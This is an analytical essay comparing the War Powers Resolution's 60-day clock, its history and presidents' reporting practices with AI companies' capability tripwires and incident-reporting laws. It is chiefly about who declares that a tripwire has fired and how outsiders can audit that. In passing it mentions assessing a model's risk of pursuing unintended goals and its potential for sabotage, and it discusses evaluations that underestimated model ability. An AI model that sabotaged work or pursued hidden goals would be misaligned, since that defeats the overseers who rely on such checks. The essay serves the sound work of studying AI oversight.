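# The War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock and AI deployment tripwires that need a human decision to fire

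## What the 60-day clock is, and what an AI deployment tripwire is

Section 5(b) of the *War Powers Resolution* (1973), a U.S. federal law, sets a 60-day limit on how long a president may keep armed forces in hostilities without the approval of Congress. AI companies, and lately some legislatures, have written similar rules, called tripwires here. A tripwire specifies in advance a condition, such as a dangerous ability in a new model, and an action that must follow, such as extra safeguards or a halt to deployment.

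The 60-day clock and most AI tripwires are discretionary triggers, which take effect only when someone decides that their condition has been met. An automatic trigger would take effect on a date or at a measured value, with no further decision. For the 60-day clock, the person who decides has nearly always been the president, whom Congress wanted to restrain. Presidents and Congresses have argued over this rule for more than fifty years, while the oldest AI company tripwire policy dates from 2023. If the two are similar enough, people who design or evaluate AI tripwires can learn from the older rule.

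### Why Congress set a deadline

Under the Constitution, Congress declares and funds wars, and the president commands the forces. By the early 1970s, many members of Congress thought presidents had taken over Congress's role as well. The United States had fought in Korea and Vietnam without a declaration of war. As Bridgeman recounts in *War Powers Resolution Reporting* (2020), American involvement in Vietnam began with military advisers whom presidents sent on their own authority, and came to include a bombing campaign in Cambodia that the executive branch hid even from Congress.

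To hide the bombing, the military briefed and launched B-52 missions as strikes on South Vietnam, then redirected the bombers in flight to targets in Cambodia, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia*. Officials destroyed the records of the real strikes and filed false ones. The public learned of the operation from Senate hearings in July 1973, a few months before Congress sent the Resolution to President Nixon.

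Nixon vetoed it in October and gave his reasons in the White House's *Vetoing House Joint Resolution 542* (1973). His main objection was that only an amendment, not an ordinary statute, could take away powers that the Constitution gives the president. He also thought deadlines made bad strategy, because an enemy might refuse to negotiate until the 60 days were up, and the United States might escalate to get results before then. He was particularly disturbed that the cut-off needed no vote, so Congress could handcuff a president "merely by doing nothing and sitting still". In passing, he complained that the bill was vague about when the 60-day rule would apply, and correctly predicted that this would cause confusion.

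Critics opposed the bill for opposite reasons in the override debate, which Teaching American History reprints as *Debate to Override President Richard Nixon's Veto of the War Powers Resolution* (1973). Senator Jacob Javits, a sponsor, argued that the bill took the decision away from the president at the moment when "an incident becomes a war". Senator Barry Goldwater thought Congress had no business fixing that moment by law. Senator Thomas Eagleton sided with Nixon for the opposite reason. He thought the bill let a president start a war anywhere, tell the Senate leaders by telephone and fight for 60 to 90 days with Congress's advance approval, and troops tend to stay once they are sent. On 7 November 1973 the House overrode the veto by 284 votes to 135, four more than it needed, and the Senate by 75 to 18.

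The statute contains an answer of sorts to Eagleton. Under section 8(d)(2), the Resolution gives the president no authority to use force that he would otherwise lack, and section 2(c) recognises only three grounds for sending forces into hostilities: a declaration of war, a specific statute, or an attack on the United States or its forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) therefore notes that the "free 60 days" reading fits the text poorly. People still read it that way. In its coverage of the Iran war, ABC News (2026) described the 60 days as a period in which the president "may freely conduct military operations". People could easily misread a grace period in an AI rule in the same way, treating a deadline for stopping as permission to continue until then.

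### How the clock works

The mechanism begins with a letter. Under section 4(a), when there is no declaration of war, the president must write to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate within 48 hours of introducing forces in any of three ways:

1. into hostilities, or into situations where the circumstances clearly indicate imminent involvement in hostilities;
2. onto another country's soil, or into its skies or waters, with equipment for combat, leaving aside deployments that are only for supply, replacement, repair or training;
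3. in numbers that substantially enlarge a combat-equipped force already in a foreign nation.

The statute does not define "hostilities", and this omission later had large consequences. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* reproduces examples for the other two kinds of letter from the House committee's 1973 report on its bill. Sending Marines to Thailand in 1962 would have called for a letter of the second kind. President Kennedy's increase in military advisers in Vietnam, from 700 to 16,000, would have called for one of the third kind. Doubling an embassy guard from five Marines to ten would not have.

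Only the first kind of letter, the section 4(a)(1) report, starts the 60-day clock, because section 5(b) refers only to that paragraph. The second and third kinds cover risky deployments in which nobody is fighting yet, and Congress wanted to hear about those without ordering every such force home after two months. But all three kinds go to the same two people and must cover the circumstances, the legal authority, and the expected scope and duration, so a president can send an adequate letter without saying which paragraph it falls under. Presidents usually do this, and since 1975 only one report has cited section 4(a)(1).

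The drafters foresaw that a president might send no report. Under section 5(b), the 60 days run from the date on which a section 4(a)(1) report "is submitted or is required to be submitted", whichever is earlier. On paper, if forces enter hostilities and the president sends no report, or sends one that leaves out the paragraph number, the clock still starts when the 48 hours expire. But the drafters did not name anyone to establish that a report was required. Congress can establish this by passing a law, as it did in 1983, when it fixed 29 August of that year as the date on which section 4(a)(1) had become operative for the American force in Lebanon.

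After 60 days, the president must "terminate" the use of those forces unless Congress has declared war or specifically authorised the operation, has extended the period by law, or cannot physically meet because of an armed attack on the United States. The president can add up to 30 days without Congress by certifying in writing that "unavoidable military necessity" for the safety of the troops requires their continued use while he withdraws them. The extension covers only the withdrawal, not further offensive action. David Janovsky of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told CBS News that it is "not a 30-day blank check" (*As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices*).

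Section 5(c) also lets Congress act at any time during unauthorised hostilities abroad, regardless of the clock, by passing a concurrent resolution that directs the president to remove the forces. A concurrent resolution passes both houses and does not go to the president for signature or veto. A 1983 Supreme Court decision in an unrelated case threw doubt on whether such a resolution can bind a president. Congress responded by adding a fast track for joint resolutions, which can also direct a withdrawal. A president can veto a joint resolution, however, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

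### The dates in 2026

The war with Iran shows how the clock is counted. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) gives the main dates. American strikes began on 28 February, and President Trump sent his report on 2 March, the last day the 48 hours allowed. The two starting points in section 5(b), the date of the report and the date it was due, therefore fell on the same day, and the 60 calendar days ended on 1 May. If he had sent the report on the day of the first strikes, the deadline would have been 29 April, so a president who uses the whole reporting window gets 62 days from the first strikes.

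With the full 30-day extension the last possible date was 31 May, though Anderson saw no sign that the administration had invoked it.

Section 6 gives Congress a tight timetable for approving a war within the 60 days, which in this case ended on 1 May. To get the fast track, a member had to introduce the authorising measure by 1 April. The first chamber's committee then had until 7 April to report it, and the second chamber's committee until 17 April. If the two versions differed, a conference committee had until 27 April. Either house can vote to relax the committee deadlines. Congress faces no penalty for missing them all, because under section 5(b) the forces must leave if Congress does nothing.

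The 2 March letter was presented only as "consistent with the War Powers Resolution" and did not cite section 4(a)(1), so Trump could still make the familiar argument that it had never started the clock. He gave up that argument on 1 May, when he wrote to Congress that hostilities had begun on 28 February. Bridgeman, speaking at a session that Brookings summarised in *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026), called this a concession that presidents of both parties have historically avoided. Trump instead maintained that the hostilities were already over, which shifted the dispute to whether the clock had stopped.

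### The five parts of a tripwire

Any tripwire has five parts, even if its drafters didn't consider each one. The triggering condition is the fact that should set it off. The declarer is the person or body whose finding that the condition holds actually sets it off. The clock is the time allowed between that finding and the required action. The default is what happens if nobody acts before the deadline. Enforcement is whatever makes the responsible party act when it would rather not.

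AI rules come in two main forms. The older one is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a company promises extra safeguards or a halt. Companies publish these promises in frontier safety frameworks. The general idea is called an "if-then commitment". If a model can do X, the company must have protections Y in place, and it will delay the model if they are not ready. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). That same month, the evaluation group now called METR set out the approach for other developers. In October, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues urged companies to make "if-then commitments" in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. At a Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to define thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could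 not keep its risks below those thresholds. Holden Karnofsky gave the idea its fullest early treatment in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024.

The other form is the legal duty to report incidents. It applies after something has gone wrong and requires a report, which may or may not lead anyone to stop anything. The European Union's AI Act contains one for the most capable general-purpose models, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, contains another. War powers law has one too. Since December 2023, the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* has required a report to several committees within 48 hours of any incident in which American forces are involved in an attack or hostilities, even defensively. This report isn't required if the president has already reported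 the incident under section 4 or has told Congress beforehand that a specific statute covers those forces. It must give the date, place, legal authority and casualties, but it doesn't start a 60-day clock.

The table compares the Resolution with one example of each form. The company example is a threshold that Anthropic applied in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The legal example is the California duty as enacted.

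| Part | War Powers Resolution, section 5(b) | Anthropic's "AI R&D-4" threshold, February 2026 | California's incident-reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | US forces enter actual or imminent hostilities | A model can fully automate entry-level AI research work | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury |
| Declarer | The president, by a section 4(a)(1) report; for a missing report, nobody named | Anthropic | The developer, on discovering the incident |
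| Clock | 60 days, plus up to 30 for withdrawal | No fixed number of days; the duty arises once a model crosses | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Default | Forces must leave unless Congress approves | If the company cannot show that a model falls short, it treats the model as over the line | The developer breaks the law; the model stays in use |
| Enforcement | No penalty in the text | None from outside the company | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, if the state attorney general sues |

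The second row is the one to worry about. In each case, the party the rule restrains also makes the finding that triggers it. There are two partial exceptions, though neither gives outsiders the power to stop anything. The words "required to be submitted" let others argue that the clock is running regardless of what the president has written, and the California law provides a channel for members of the public to report incidents too.

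On paper, the Resolution requires the war to end by default if Congress is silent, which was Nixon's complaint. But if the president is also silent, or sends a letter that could fall under any of the three paragraphs, someone else has to establish that the 60 days have begun. Until someone does, the default does not take effect and the war goes on.

Anthropic's case has the same structure. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to write an affirmative case, a reasoned argument that it had identified and dealt with the most immediate risks of the model pursuing unintended goals. The policy then in force leaned towards caution, as the table shows, but the company also judged whether its own showing was good enough. It determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. To its credit, it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required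 more subjective judgement than it would like, and it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with a new version.

Enforcement is weak in every case, though California can impose a fine. The Resolution contains no penalty and names no court to hear a complaint. Anderson thinks the main pressure on a president to comply this early in a conflict is his own sense of a constitutional duty to obey the law. He sees litigation and the need for Congress's cooperation as slower pressures that grow as a war drags on.

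### Where the comparison is weak

No published work appears to compare the 60-day clock with AI tripwires. This comparison is a first attempt, and the analogy fails in some obvious ways.

The largest difference is that a president who ignores the deadline can claim constitutional powers that no statute can remove. Nixon made that claim in 1973 and Trump repeated it in 2026, although Bridgeman notes that some administrations in between accepted that Congress may impose a 60-day limit. An AI company can't make that claim, and a legislature can order it to stop, fine it and send inspectors by ordinary statute. The Resolution's poor record therefore probably makes binding a company by law look harder than it is.

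The comparison may well understate how hard it is for a company to bind itself. Congress wrote the Resolution to restrain the president and has never amended it, whereas a company writes its framework to restrain itself and can revise it whenever it likes. Anthropic's policy went through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. A company also has no rival body like Congress, whose members can force a public vote on whether the condition has been met.

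The other big difference is that a company can build a model with a dangerous ability and not know it, whereas a president cannot order air strikes without knowing it. Nobody doubted that American bombs were falling on Iran, and the arguments were about which legal words applied. Cambodia shows that a government can hide a bombing campaign for a while, but the people who ordered it knew what they were doing. A model's dangerous ability may show up only under testing, which is mostly designed and run by the company itself. If the testing is poor, the company can cross its own threshold in good faith and have nothing to declare. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

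## Finding out whether a tripwire has ever fired

A popular claim about the 60-day clock is that nobody has ever triggered it. The Congressional Research Service came close to this in 2010, when it noted several cases in which no branch of government had been "willing to trigger" the mechanism. The popular version turns several cases into all of them, and it could mean any of these:

- No president has formally declared that the clock is running. This is nearly true. President Ford did it once, in 1975.
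- The clock has never started in law. This is false. It has probably started dozens of times.
- The clock has never ended a military operation. The public record is too thin to tell.

Anyone judging an AI tripwire has the same problem. If a company has never declared that a model crossed its threshold, its models may all be harmless, or one may be dangerous and the rule may not work.

### Counting the reports

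The best evidence comes from Bridgeman's 2020 study, which draws on the *War Powers Resolution Reporting Project*, a database at the Reiss Center at New York University's law school. Researchers there collected every unclassified 48-hour report they could find up to the end of 2019, 105 in all. In the earliest, from April 1975, Ford reported that American forces were moving refugees to safer parts of South Vietnam. In the last, from November 2019, Trump reported sending more forces to Saudi Arabia.

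Presidents rarely name the paragraph they are reporting under, so the Reiss Center's researchers had to infer it from the text. According to the center's *Methodology*, they checked each letter against all three paragraphs and recorded how clearly the president had indicated each one. A president might name the paragraph or use its terms, describe the same thing in other words (such as an "exchange of fire"), deny that the paragraph applied, or say too little to judge. Another researcher then checked the whole dataset, and experts who had worked on war powers in the executive branch spot-checked it.

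The team used the executive branch's own interpretations of disputed words such as "hostilities" as far as it could. This was sensible, because a president could hardly object that the definitions were too broad. The House committee had a broader meaning in mind in 1973, and using it would probably have produced a higher count.

Even so, they found 38 reports of actual or imminent hostilities. Another 66 covered deployments without fighting, and one was too vague to classify. Only one of the 38 cites section 4(a)(1). In the other 37, the president described a situation that met the section's condition but did not cite it. Bridgeman concludes that all 38 started the clock, since section 5(b) does not depend on how the president labels the report, but no court has confirmed this for any of them.

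It is much harder to establish what happened to the clock afterwards. In 17 of the 38 cases, the action lasted only one or two days, so it was over before the report was due and there was nothing left to stop. In 19 of the other 21, the president gave only an open-ended duration, typically that the forces would stay until they had finished the mission, and in one he gave no estimate. The law doesn't require another report until six months after the first, which is four months after the 60 days are up.

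Bridgeman accepts that in the first 48 hours of an operation it can be hard to predict how long it will last. But she points out that the Defense Department generally makes such estimates, so it should know more than Congress hears.

The Congressional Research Service gives a higher total over a shorter period, 168 reports up to March 2017, because its list includes updates on operations that a president had already reported. Section 4(c) requires an update at least every six months while an operation continues. In April 1994, for example, President Clinton wrote that American ships enforcing an embargo on Haiti had boarded 712 vessels. He had first reported the operation exactly six months earlier. Bridgeman left such letters out, and the database stores them separately. The Reiss Center's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) puts the totals at more than 125 for 48-hour reports and more than 80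 for periodic ones.

In both counts, only one report cites section 4(a)(1). Most of the 168 reports had no reason to cite it, so a rate of one in 38, or just under 3%, is fairer to presidents, though still very low.

Both counts also stop before 2020. Since then, the closest thing to a second declaration has been Trump's letter of 1 May 2026, in which he gave a date for the start of hostilities with Iran.

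### The one report that named the paragraph

On 12 May 1975 Cambodian patrol boats fired on the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship sailing from Hong Kong to Thailand, and seized it with its crew. Three days later President Ford described the American response in a letter to Congress, the White House's *Text of a Letter to the Speaker and the President Pro Tem* (1975). American aircraft fired warning shots across the ship's bow on 13 May, and that evening American forces began attacking Cambodian patrol boats, destroying three and disabling four. On 14 May Marines landed on the island of Koh Tang to look for the crew, other Marines boarded the *Mayaguez*, and aircraft struck military targets on the mainland. By about 11:30 that night the whole crew was safe aboard an American warship.

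Ford wrote that he was "taking note of Section 4(a)(1)", which started a clock that would have run out on 14 July. He also wrote that his forces had "begun the process of disengagement and withdrawal". The Congressional Research Service describes them as already out of the area when he reported. Either way, the operation was all but over when the clock started. The Reiss Center's database entry, *Report 19750515A*, dates the activity to 12–14 May.

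The Department of War, the renamed Defense Department, counts 41 Americans killed in the operation, including 23 who died when a helicopter crashed after a mechanical failure. But naming the paragraph did not constrain Ford, so his report is weak evidence that a president would ever start the clock on a war he meant to continue. An AI company would be in a similar position if it withdrew a model and only then declared that the model had crossed a threshold.

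Ford also seems to have routinely cited specific paragraphs of section 4(a). In April 1975, he cited section 4(a)(2), which does not start the 60-day clock, in his reports on moving refugees from Danang and evacuating Americans from Cambodia. Later presidents mostly stopped citing specific paragraphs.

### What "consistent with" means

Most presidents since Carter have instead described their reports as "consistent with" the Resolution. Carter used the phrase in 1980, when he reported the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. A commentator writing for Carleton University says presidents usually act "pursuant to" their own powers as commander in chief and report "consistent with" a law whose constitutionality no president since Nixon has formally acknowledged. The commentator thinks Trump dropped "consistent with" from his March 2026 letter on Iran, but Anderson quotes the phrase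 from that letter.

A president who reported "pursuant to the War Powers Resolution" would suggest that the law obliged him to report. Writing "consistent with" instead lets him send the same information and still argue that he didn't have to. Bridgeman doubts that this has mattered much in practice, because presidents have not contested the duty to report.

Presidents can report "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution to preserve their constitutional objection to it, but the 60-day clock doesn't start because their reports leave out the paragraph number, 4(a)(1). The phrase can be used with a paragraph number. In 1982 President Reagan reported sending peacekeepers to the Sinai "consistent with Section 4(a)(2)". A president could also write "consistent with section 4(a)(1)", which would start the clock and keep his constitutional objection intact. The Congressional Research Service calls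 the time limit "a major factor" in presidents' reluctance to report under that paragraph, and in Congress's reluctance to insist on it.

Presidents have mostly complied with the easy part of the War Powers Resolution, which is sending a letter, and avoided the part that would make them end a war. A company has the same incentive if declaring that a tripwire has fired would halt its product. If it can publish a long safety report without making that declaration, outsiders can learn little from its openness in the report about whether it would ever make one.

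### Has the clock deterred wars?

On a more favourable reading, the clock gives presidents a good reason to get a vote before going to war, because an unauthorised war becomes unlawful after 60 days. Congress authorised the Gulf War in 1991, the campaign after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, which Bridgeman counts as the major wars since Vietnam. If a president gets a vote first, the clock never has to stop anything, so a tripwire that works this way would appear from the outside never to have fired.

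Grenada and Panama are smaller cases that also fit. American forces invaded Grenada on 25 October 1983. A week later the House voted 403 to 23 that section 4(a)(1) had applied since the invasion. The Senate had passed a similar measure by 64 to 20, but neither measure became law. On 17 November the White House spokesman said no law was needed, because the combat troops would leave within the 60 to 90 days. They were out by 15 December, 51 days after the landing. After the invasion of Panama in December 1989, the extra combat forces left within 55 days.

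The Reagan administration limited its military advisers in El Salvador to 55, although the House had rejected an amendment that would have required a section 4(a)(1) report for more than 55. The Congressional Research Service lists Grenada and El Salvador among the cases that defenders of the Resolution cite.

The spokesman's remark shows that officials had the time limit in mind, but not that they would have stayed longer without it. The whole deterrence reading has the same problem. Bridgeman herself warns that her dataset alone can't establish deterrence, and there are several reasons to agree with her.

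The first President Bush may have wanted the 1991 vote for other reasons. According to PBS's *Congress hasn't officially declared war since WWII*, he asked Congress for "support" rather than "authorization", and only after the United Nations had backed him. His son's first report after September 11 relied on the president's constitutional powers, and mentioned the statute Congress had just passed only as part of keeping Congress informed. A president starting a large war wants money, allies and political cover, so would probably want a vote even if the Resolution did not exist.

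The comparison also covers only five large wars, too few to support much of a conclusion. Of the two before the War Powers Resolution, Truman fought in Korea without authorisation from Congress, while Johnson had some authorisation for Vietnam in the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution of 1964. All three in Bridgeman's period after 1973 had some authorisation. The 2026 war with Iran has since become an exception, because Congress had not authorised it when its 60 days ran out.

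The database also includes only reports of operations that went ahead. If a president ever dropped a plan because of the clock, that would be the best evidence of deterrence, but it wouldn't appear there. The 17 very short actions aren't clear evidence of deterrence either. Presidents may have chosen short operations because of the clock, or the operations may have been raids and rescues, which are short anyway.

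Any deterrence there is has not extended to smaller uses of force. In 34 of the 38 hostilities reports, the president relied only on his own authority. Bridgeman thinks half of those went beyond the traditional grounds for acting without Congress, such as repelling attacks and rescuing Americans.

The clock may also have changed presidents' legal arguments more than their actions. In September 2014, about two weeks before the 60 days would have run out on air strikes in Iraq, President Obama began to claim that the 2001 authorisation covered the campaign against Islamic State. Bridgeman notes that the deadline may have encouraged him to stretch that authorisation.

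One possible test is to compare how many operations end just before day 60 with how many end just after it. If the clock restrains presidents, more should end just before. Grenada and Panama fit, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern. A proper test would require the actual length of each operation, which the presidents' open-ended estimates don't provide.

Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, says the Resolution works "primarily as a minimal reporting framework". That fairly describes what presidents put in their letters, but it is less well supported as an account of how they behave. Anderson argues that Trump, like his predecessors, has adjusted the pace and scope of military operations so that he can claim to comply. A president would have no reason to do that if the clock meant nothing to him.

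### How to judge a tripwire that has never fired

Suppose an AI company has had a capability threshold for three years and has never declared that a model crossed it. To judge the threshold, an outsider has to decide what counts as firing, then compare how many times it fired with how many events should have set it off.

A worked example shows how much depends on the number of events. The figures in it are invented. Start with even odds that the tripwire works. If it works, it has a 90% chance of firing each time a qualifying event occurs. If it doesn't, it still has a 5% chance, because someone may declare the condition met under public pressure, say. After *n* qualifying events and no firing, the probability that the tripwire works is

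0.1ⁿ / (0.1ⁿ + 0.95ⁿ)

| Qualifying events, all silent | Chance of this silence if the tripwire works | Chance of this silence if it does not | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 86% | 0.1% |

If three qualifying events pass with no sign that the tripwire fired, an outsider can almost rule out that it works. If there are no qualifying events, the outsider learns nothing from the silence, however many years it lasts.

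The calculation treats each event as a separate test, which can give the evidence too much weight. If the same people apply the same reading of the rule every time, the second and third silences may add little to the first. In the extreme case, all three amount to one and the probability stays at 9.5%, which still counts against the tripwire.

Not knowing whether any events occurred makes a much bigger difference. If the outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that three qualifying events took place and a 50% chance that none did, the same silence lowers the probability that the tripwire works only from 50% to about 35%. A company that tells outsiders little about its models therefore also keeps them from losing as much confidence in its tripwire.

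Deterrence complicates the top row of the table. If a working rule makes people avoid the condition, a period without events is mild evidence that the rule works. Suppose a crossing would occur in 60% of such periods without an effective rule and in 30% with one. A period with no crossing would then raise a 50% probability that the rule is effective to about 64%. But justifying the 60% takes evidence from outside the tripwire, such as records of a plan that the company dropped because of the rule. A company that claims credit for deterrence should be able to produce such evidence.

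For the 60-day clock, we can count the tripwire as fired when the president declares that the clock is running. There were 38 qualifying events in Bridgeman's period. At the invented rates above, a working tripwire would have fired about 34 times and a broken one about twice. The actual one fired once, so the Resolution has clearly failed as a device for getting presidents to declare that they are in hostilities.

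If firing means ending an operation, only an unauthorised operation still under way on day 60 qualifies. Of the 38 reports, 17 concerned actions that were over within two days, and another four cited authority from Congress. That leaves at most 17 others that could qualify, but the reports don't show how many of those operations reached day 60, and the calculation requires that number.

### Who should keep the log

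Someone other than the declarer has to compile the list of qualifying events, because a declarer who doesn't want to declare an event has the same reason not to record it. If the company's own declarations are the only record, every period without a declaration looks like the top row of the table, and even a long one can't be evidence that the tripwire isn't working.

The Reiss Center's database shows that outsiders can build such a log, but it has gaps. It relies on letters that presidents write, and it leaves out classified reports, including the one Trump sent in January 2020 after the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. It also omits covert operations, which the executive branch believes the Resolution doesn't cover. To fill some of the gaps, the researchers studied a separate sample of military actions that presidents had not reported, taken from lists by the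 Congressional Research Service. The sample showed, for instance, that Reagan reported a clash with Libya in 1986 but not the shooting down of Libyan jets in 1981 and 1989, an inconsistency that nobody could have found from his reports alone.

It is unclear whether anyone keeps a log like this for AI capability thresholds. The arrangements described earlier don't qualify, because Anthropic judges its own models and California requires reports of incidents rather than threshold crossings.

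An outside log would need an entry for every new model, whether or not the company declared anything. Each entry would record which thresholds applied, who ran the tests, how close the model came, and what the company decided. Outsiders would also need to retest older models as testing methods improve. Ideally, they would follow the Reiss Center's example and apply the company's own definition of the threshold first, so that the company can't dismiss the result as someone else's standard. Models that a company uses only internally would still be missing unless it gave the testers access, much as classified operations are missing from the database.

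## Defining and measuring the condition that should fire it

Anyone who keeps a log of qualifying events has to know what qualifies. Congress made the 60-day clock depend on "hostilities" but didn't define the word. In 2011 and 2025, a president continued air strikes after day 60 by arguing that they were not hostilities. AI companies have defined some of their terms more carefully, but they still rely on words like "significantly" and have to apply their definitions to models whose abilities are hard to measure.

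### Two meanings of "hostilities"

The House Foreign Affairs Committee explained in its 1973 report on the bill that its drafters had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because they thought the new word was somewhat broader. The committee wanted it to cover actual fighting and also "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired", if there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict. It did not include this explanation in the bill itself.

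Two years later Congress asked the executive branch how it interpreted "hostilities". The State Department's legal adviser, Monroe Leigh, and the Defense Department's general counsel, Martin Hoffmann, replied that American units had to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". They said imminent hostilities required a serious risk to American forces from hostile fire.

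These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same event. If two fleets confront each other and war looks close, the committee would call that hostilities. Leigh and Hoffmann would not, though they might call it imminent hostilities if the American ships were at serious risk. If an American ship fires missiles at someone who can't shoot back, that meets the committee's definition because fighting has begun, but not Leigh and Hoffmann's, because there has been no exchange of fire.

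Later officials narrowed the meaning of "hostilities" further. In a 1980 opinion, the Justice Department excluded sporadic military or paramilitary attacks on American forces stationed abroad. In 1993, the State Department told a congressman that "intermittent military engagements" did not require a withdrawal after 60 days.

Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* argues that the committee's meaning should prevail because Congress held it when it passed the law, and the executive branch came up with its own version later. This is a good argument about how to read statutes, but the sponsors weakened it. When the word's vagueness came up at a House hearing in 1973, Senator Javits agreed that it was vague and said "that decision would be for the President to make", which left the definition to the person he was trying to restrain.

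The clock applies when a president has "introduced" forces into "hostilities," and a president can dispute either word. The Friends Committee on National Legislation's *Efforts to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution and the Meaning of "Hostilities"* (2026) describes an argument that forces already in the area when the shooting began were never introduced into hostilities.

### Libya, 2011

The United States and its allies began operations against Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya on 19 March 2011, and President Obama reported to Congress within 48 hours. On 4 April the United States handed command to NATO and moved to a supporting role. The 60th day after Obama's letter was 20 May. Congress had not authorised the operation by then, but American forces continued to take part.

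Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 28 June, in testimony titled *Libya and War Powers* (2011). He didn't challenge the Resolution. He argued that the operation fell outside "hostilities" because it was limited in four ways at once:

1. **Mission.** American forces were supporting a NATO-led operation to protect civilians, under a United Nations resolution.
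2. **Exposure.** There had been no American casualties, no serious threat of them, and no active exchanges of fire with hostile forces.
3. **Risk of escalation.** There were no American ground troops and little chance of a wider war.
4. **Military means.** Americans mostly supplied intelligence and refuelling. Their own strikes were limited to suppressing air defences and hitting particular targets with Predator drones.

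Koh said that he might have reached a different conclusion if any of these elements had been missing, or present to a different degree. But he gave no weights or cut-offs. He didn't say how many drone strikes would have been too many, or whether one American death would have been enough. Nobody could use the four factors to work out the answer in advance, so they are more useful for defending a decision than for triggering one.

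Koh also pointed out that earlier administrations had denied or declined to acknowledge hostilities in bloodier situations. In Lebanon in 1983, attackers killed four Marines and wounded several dozen while the Reagan administration maintained that the force was not in hostilities. In Grenada the same year, nearly 20 Americans died. Presidents' willingness to take these positions doesn't show that they were right, and in the Lebanon case Congress had passed a law that contradicted the president. If a declarer can cite its own past denials as precedent, the condition will tend to get narrower over time.

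Senator Richard Lugar, the committee's senior Republican, asked Koh in writing whether American forces were in an armed conflict in Libya. Koh replied in *Questions for the Record* (2011) that they were, for the purposes of international law. Under the House committee's meaning, this would have put them in "hostilities" too, since the drafters chose that term because it was broader than "armed conflict".

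Some of the government's own lawyers also disagreed with Koh. Goldsmith (2011), in *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh*, relays a report by the journalist Charlie Savage that two of them had advised Obama that the operation did amount to hostilities, and that the clock therefore bound him. They were Caroline Krass, acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law from within the Justice Department, and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel. Because "hostilities" was undefined, Obama could choose between their reading and Koh's.

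Koh had support in Congress. The Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, said the Resolution had "no application" to Libya. The Speaker of the House, John Boehner, said on 1 June that the administration had met its legal requirements, but later that month he warned Obama that the administration would be in violation unless it got authorisation or withdrew.

On the day of Koh's testimony, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 14 to 5 for a resolution that would have authorised the operation for up to a year. Lugar had added a clause stating that American operations since 4 April "constitute hostilities" and could continue only under the conditions of section 5(b). The committee's *Authorizing the Limited Use of the United States Armed Forces* (2011) records that he thought the administration's claim was "legally dubious" and wanted to stop future presidents from using it as a precedent.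 He still voted against the resolution because he opposed the intervention itself. Senator John Kerry voted for it, a week after saying he did not think the American role rose to the level of hostilities.

The last major action on the resolution was on 5 July, when the Senate withdrew a motion to take it up, according to the U.S. Congress's *Bill Summary & Status* (2011). Lugar's fear seems to have been justified, since Ma, in *The War Powers Resolution and the Concept of Hostilities*, traces the executive branch's current standard to Koh's testimony.

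### The boat strikes, 2025

On 2 September 2025 the United States began air strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, and later the Pacific. President Trump reported the first strike to Congress on 4 September, so the 60 days were due to end on 3 November. Just Security counted 15 strikes and 65 deaths by 2 November.

As the deadline approached, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told a handful of lawmakers that the 60-day limit did not apply. A senior official explained why in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*. The official said that drones launched from ships were carrying out most of the strikes, too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American, so the operation did "not rise to the level of 'hostilities'".

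The September letter is hard to reconcile with this. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) points out that, of the three grounds for a 48-hour report, only hostilities could have applied. The administration could say it reported as a courtesy, but it would still have treated the same kind of strike, on the same kind of target in the same waters, as worth reporting in September and not covered by the Resolution in November.

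Presidents had also reported earlier strikes from a safe distance as hostilities. Clinton did so for cruise missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, Obama for strikes on Houthi radar sites in Yemen in 2016, and Trump himself for strikes on the Syrian government in 2017 and 2018.

Koh had relied on four factors together, including a supporting role in someone else's mission. The 2025 official relied only on the second, the safety of American personnel. Under that test, a country's attacks are less likely to count as hostilities if it can kill from a distance without endangering its own personnel, however many people it kills. The strikes had killed at least 240 people by late October 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people* (2026). Another strike on 30 November, more than a year after the deadline, killed six, according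 to Military Times' *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (2026).

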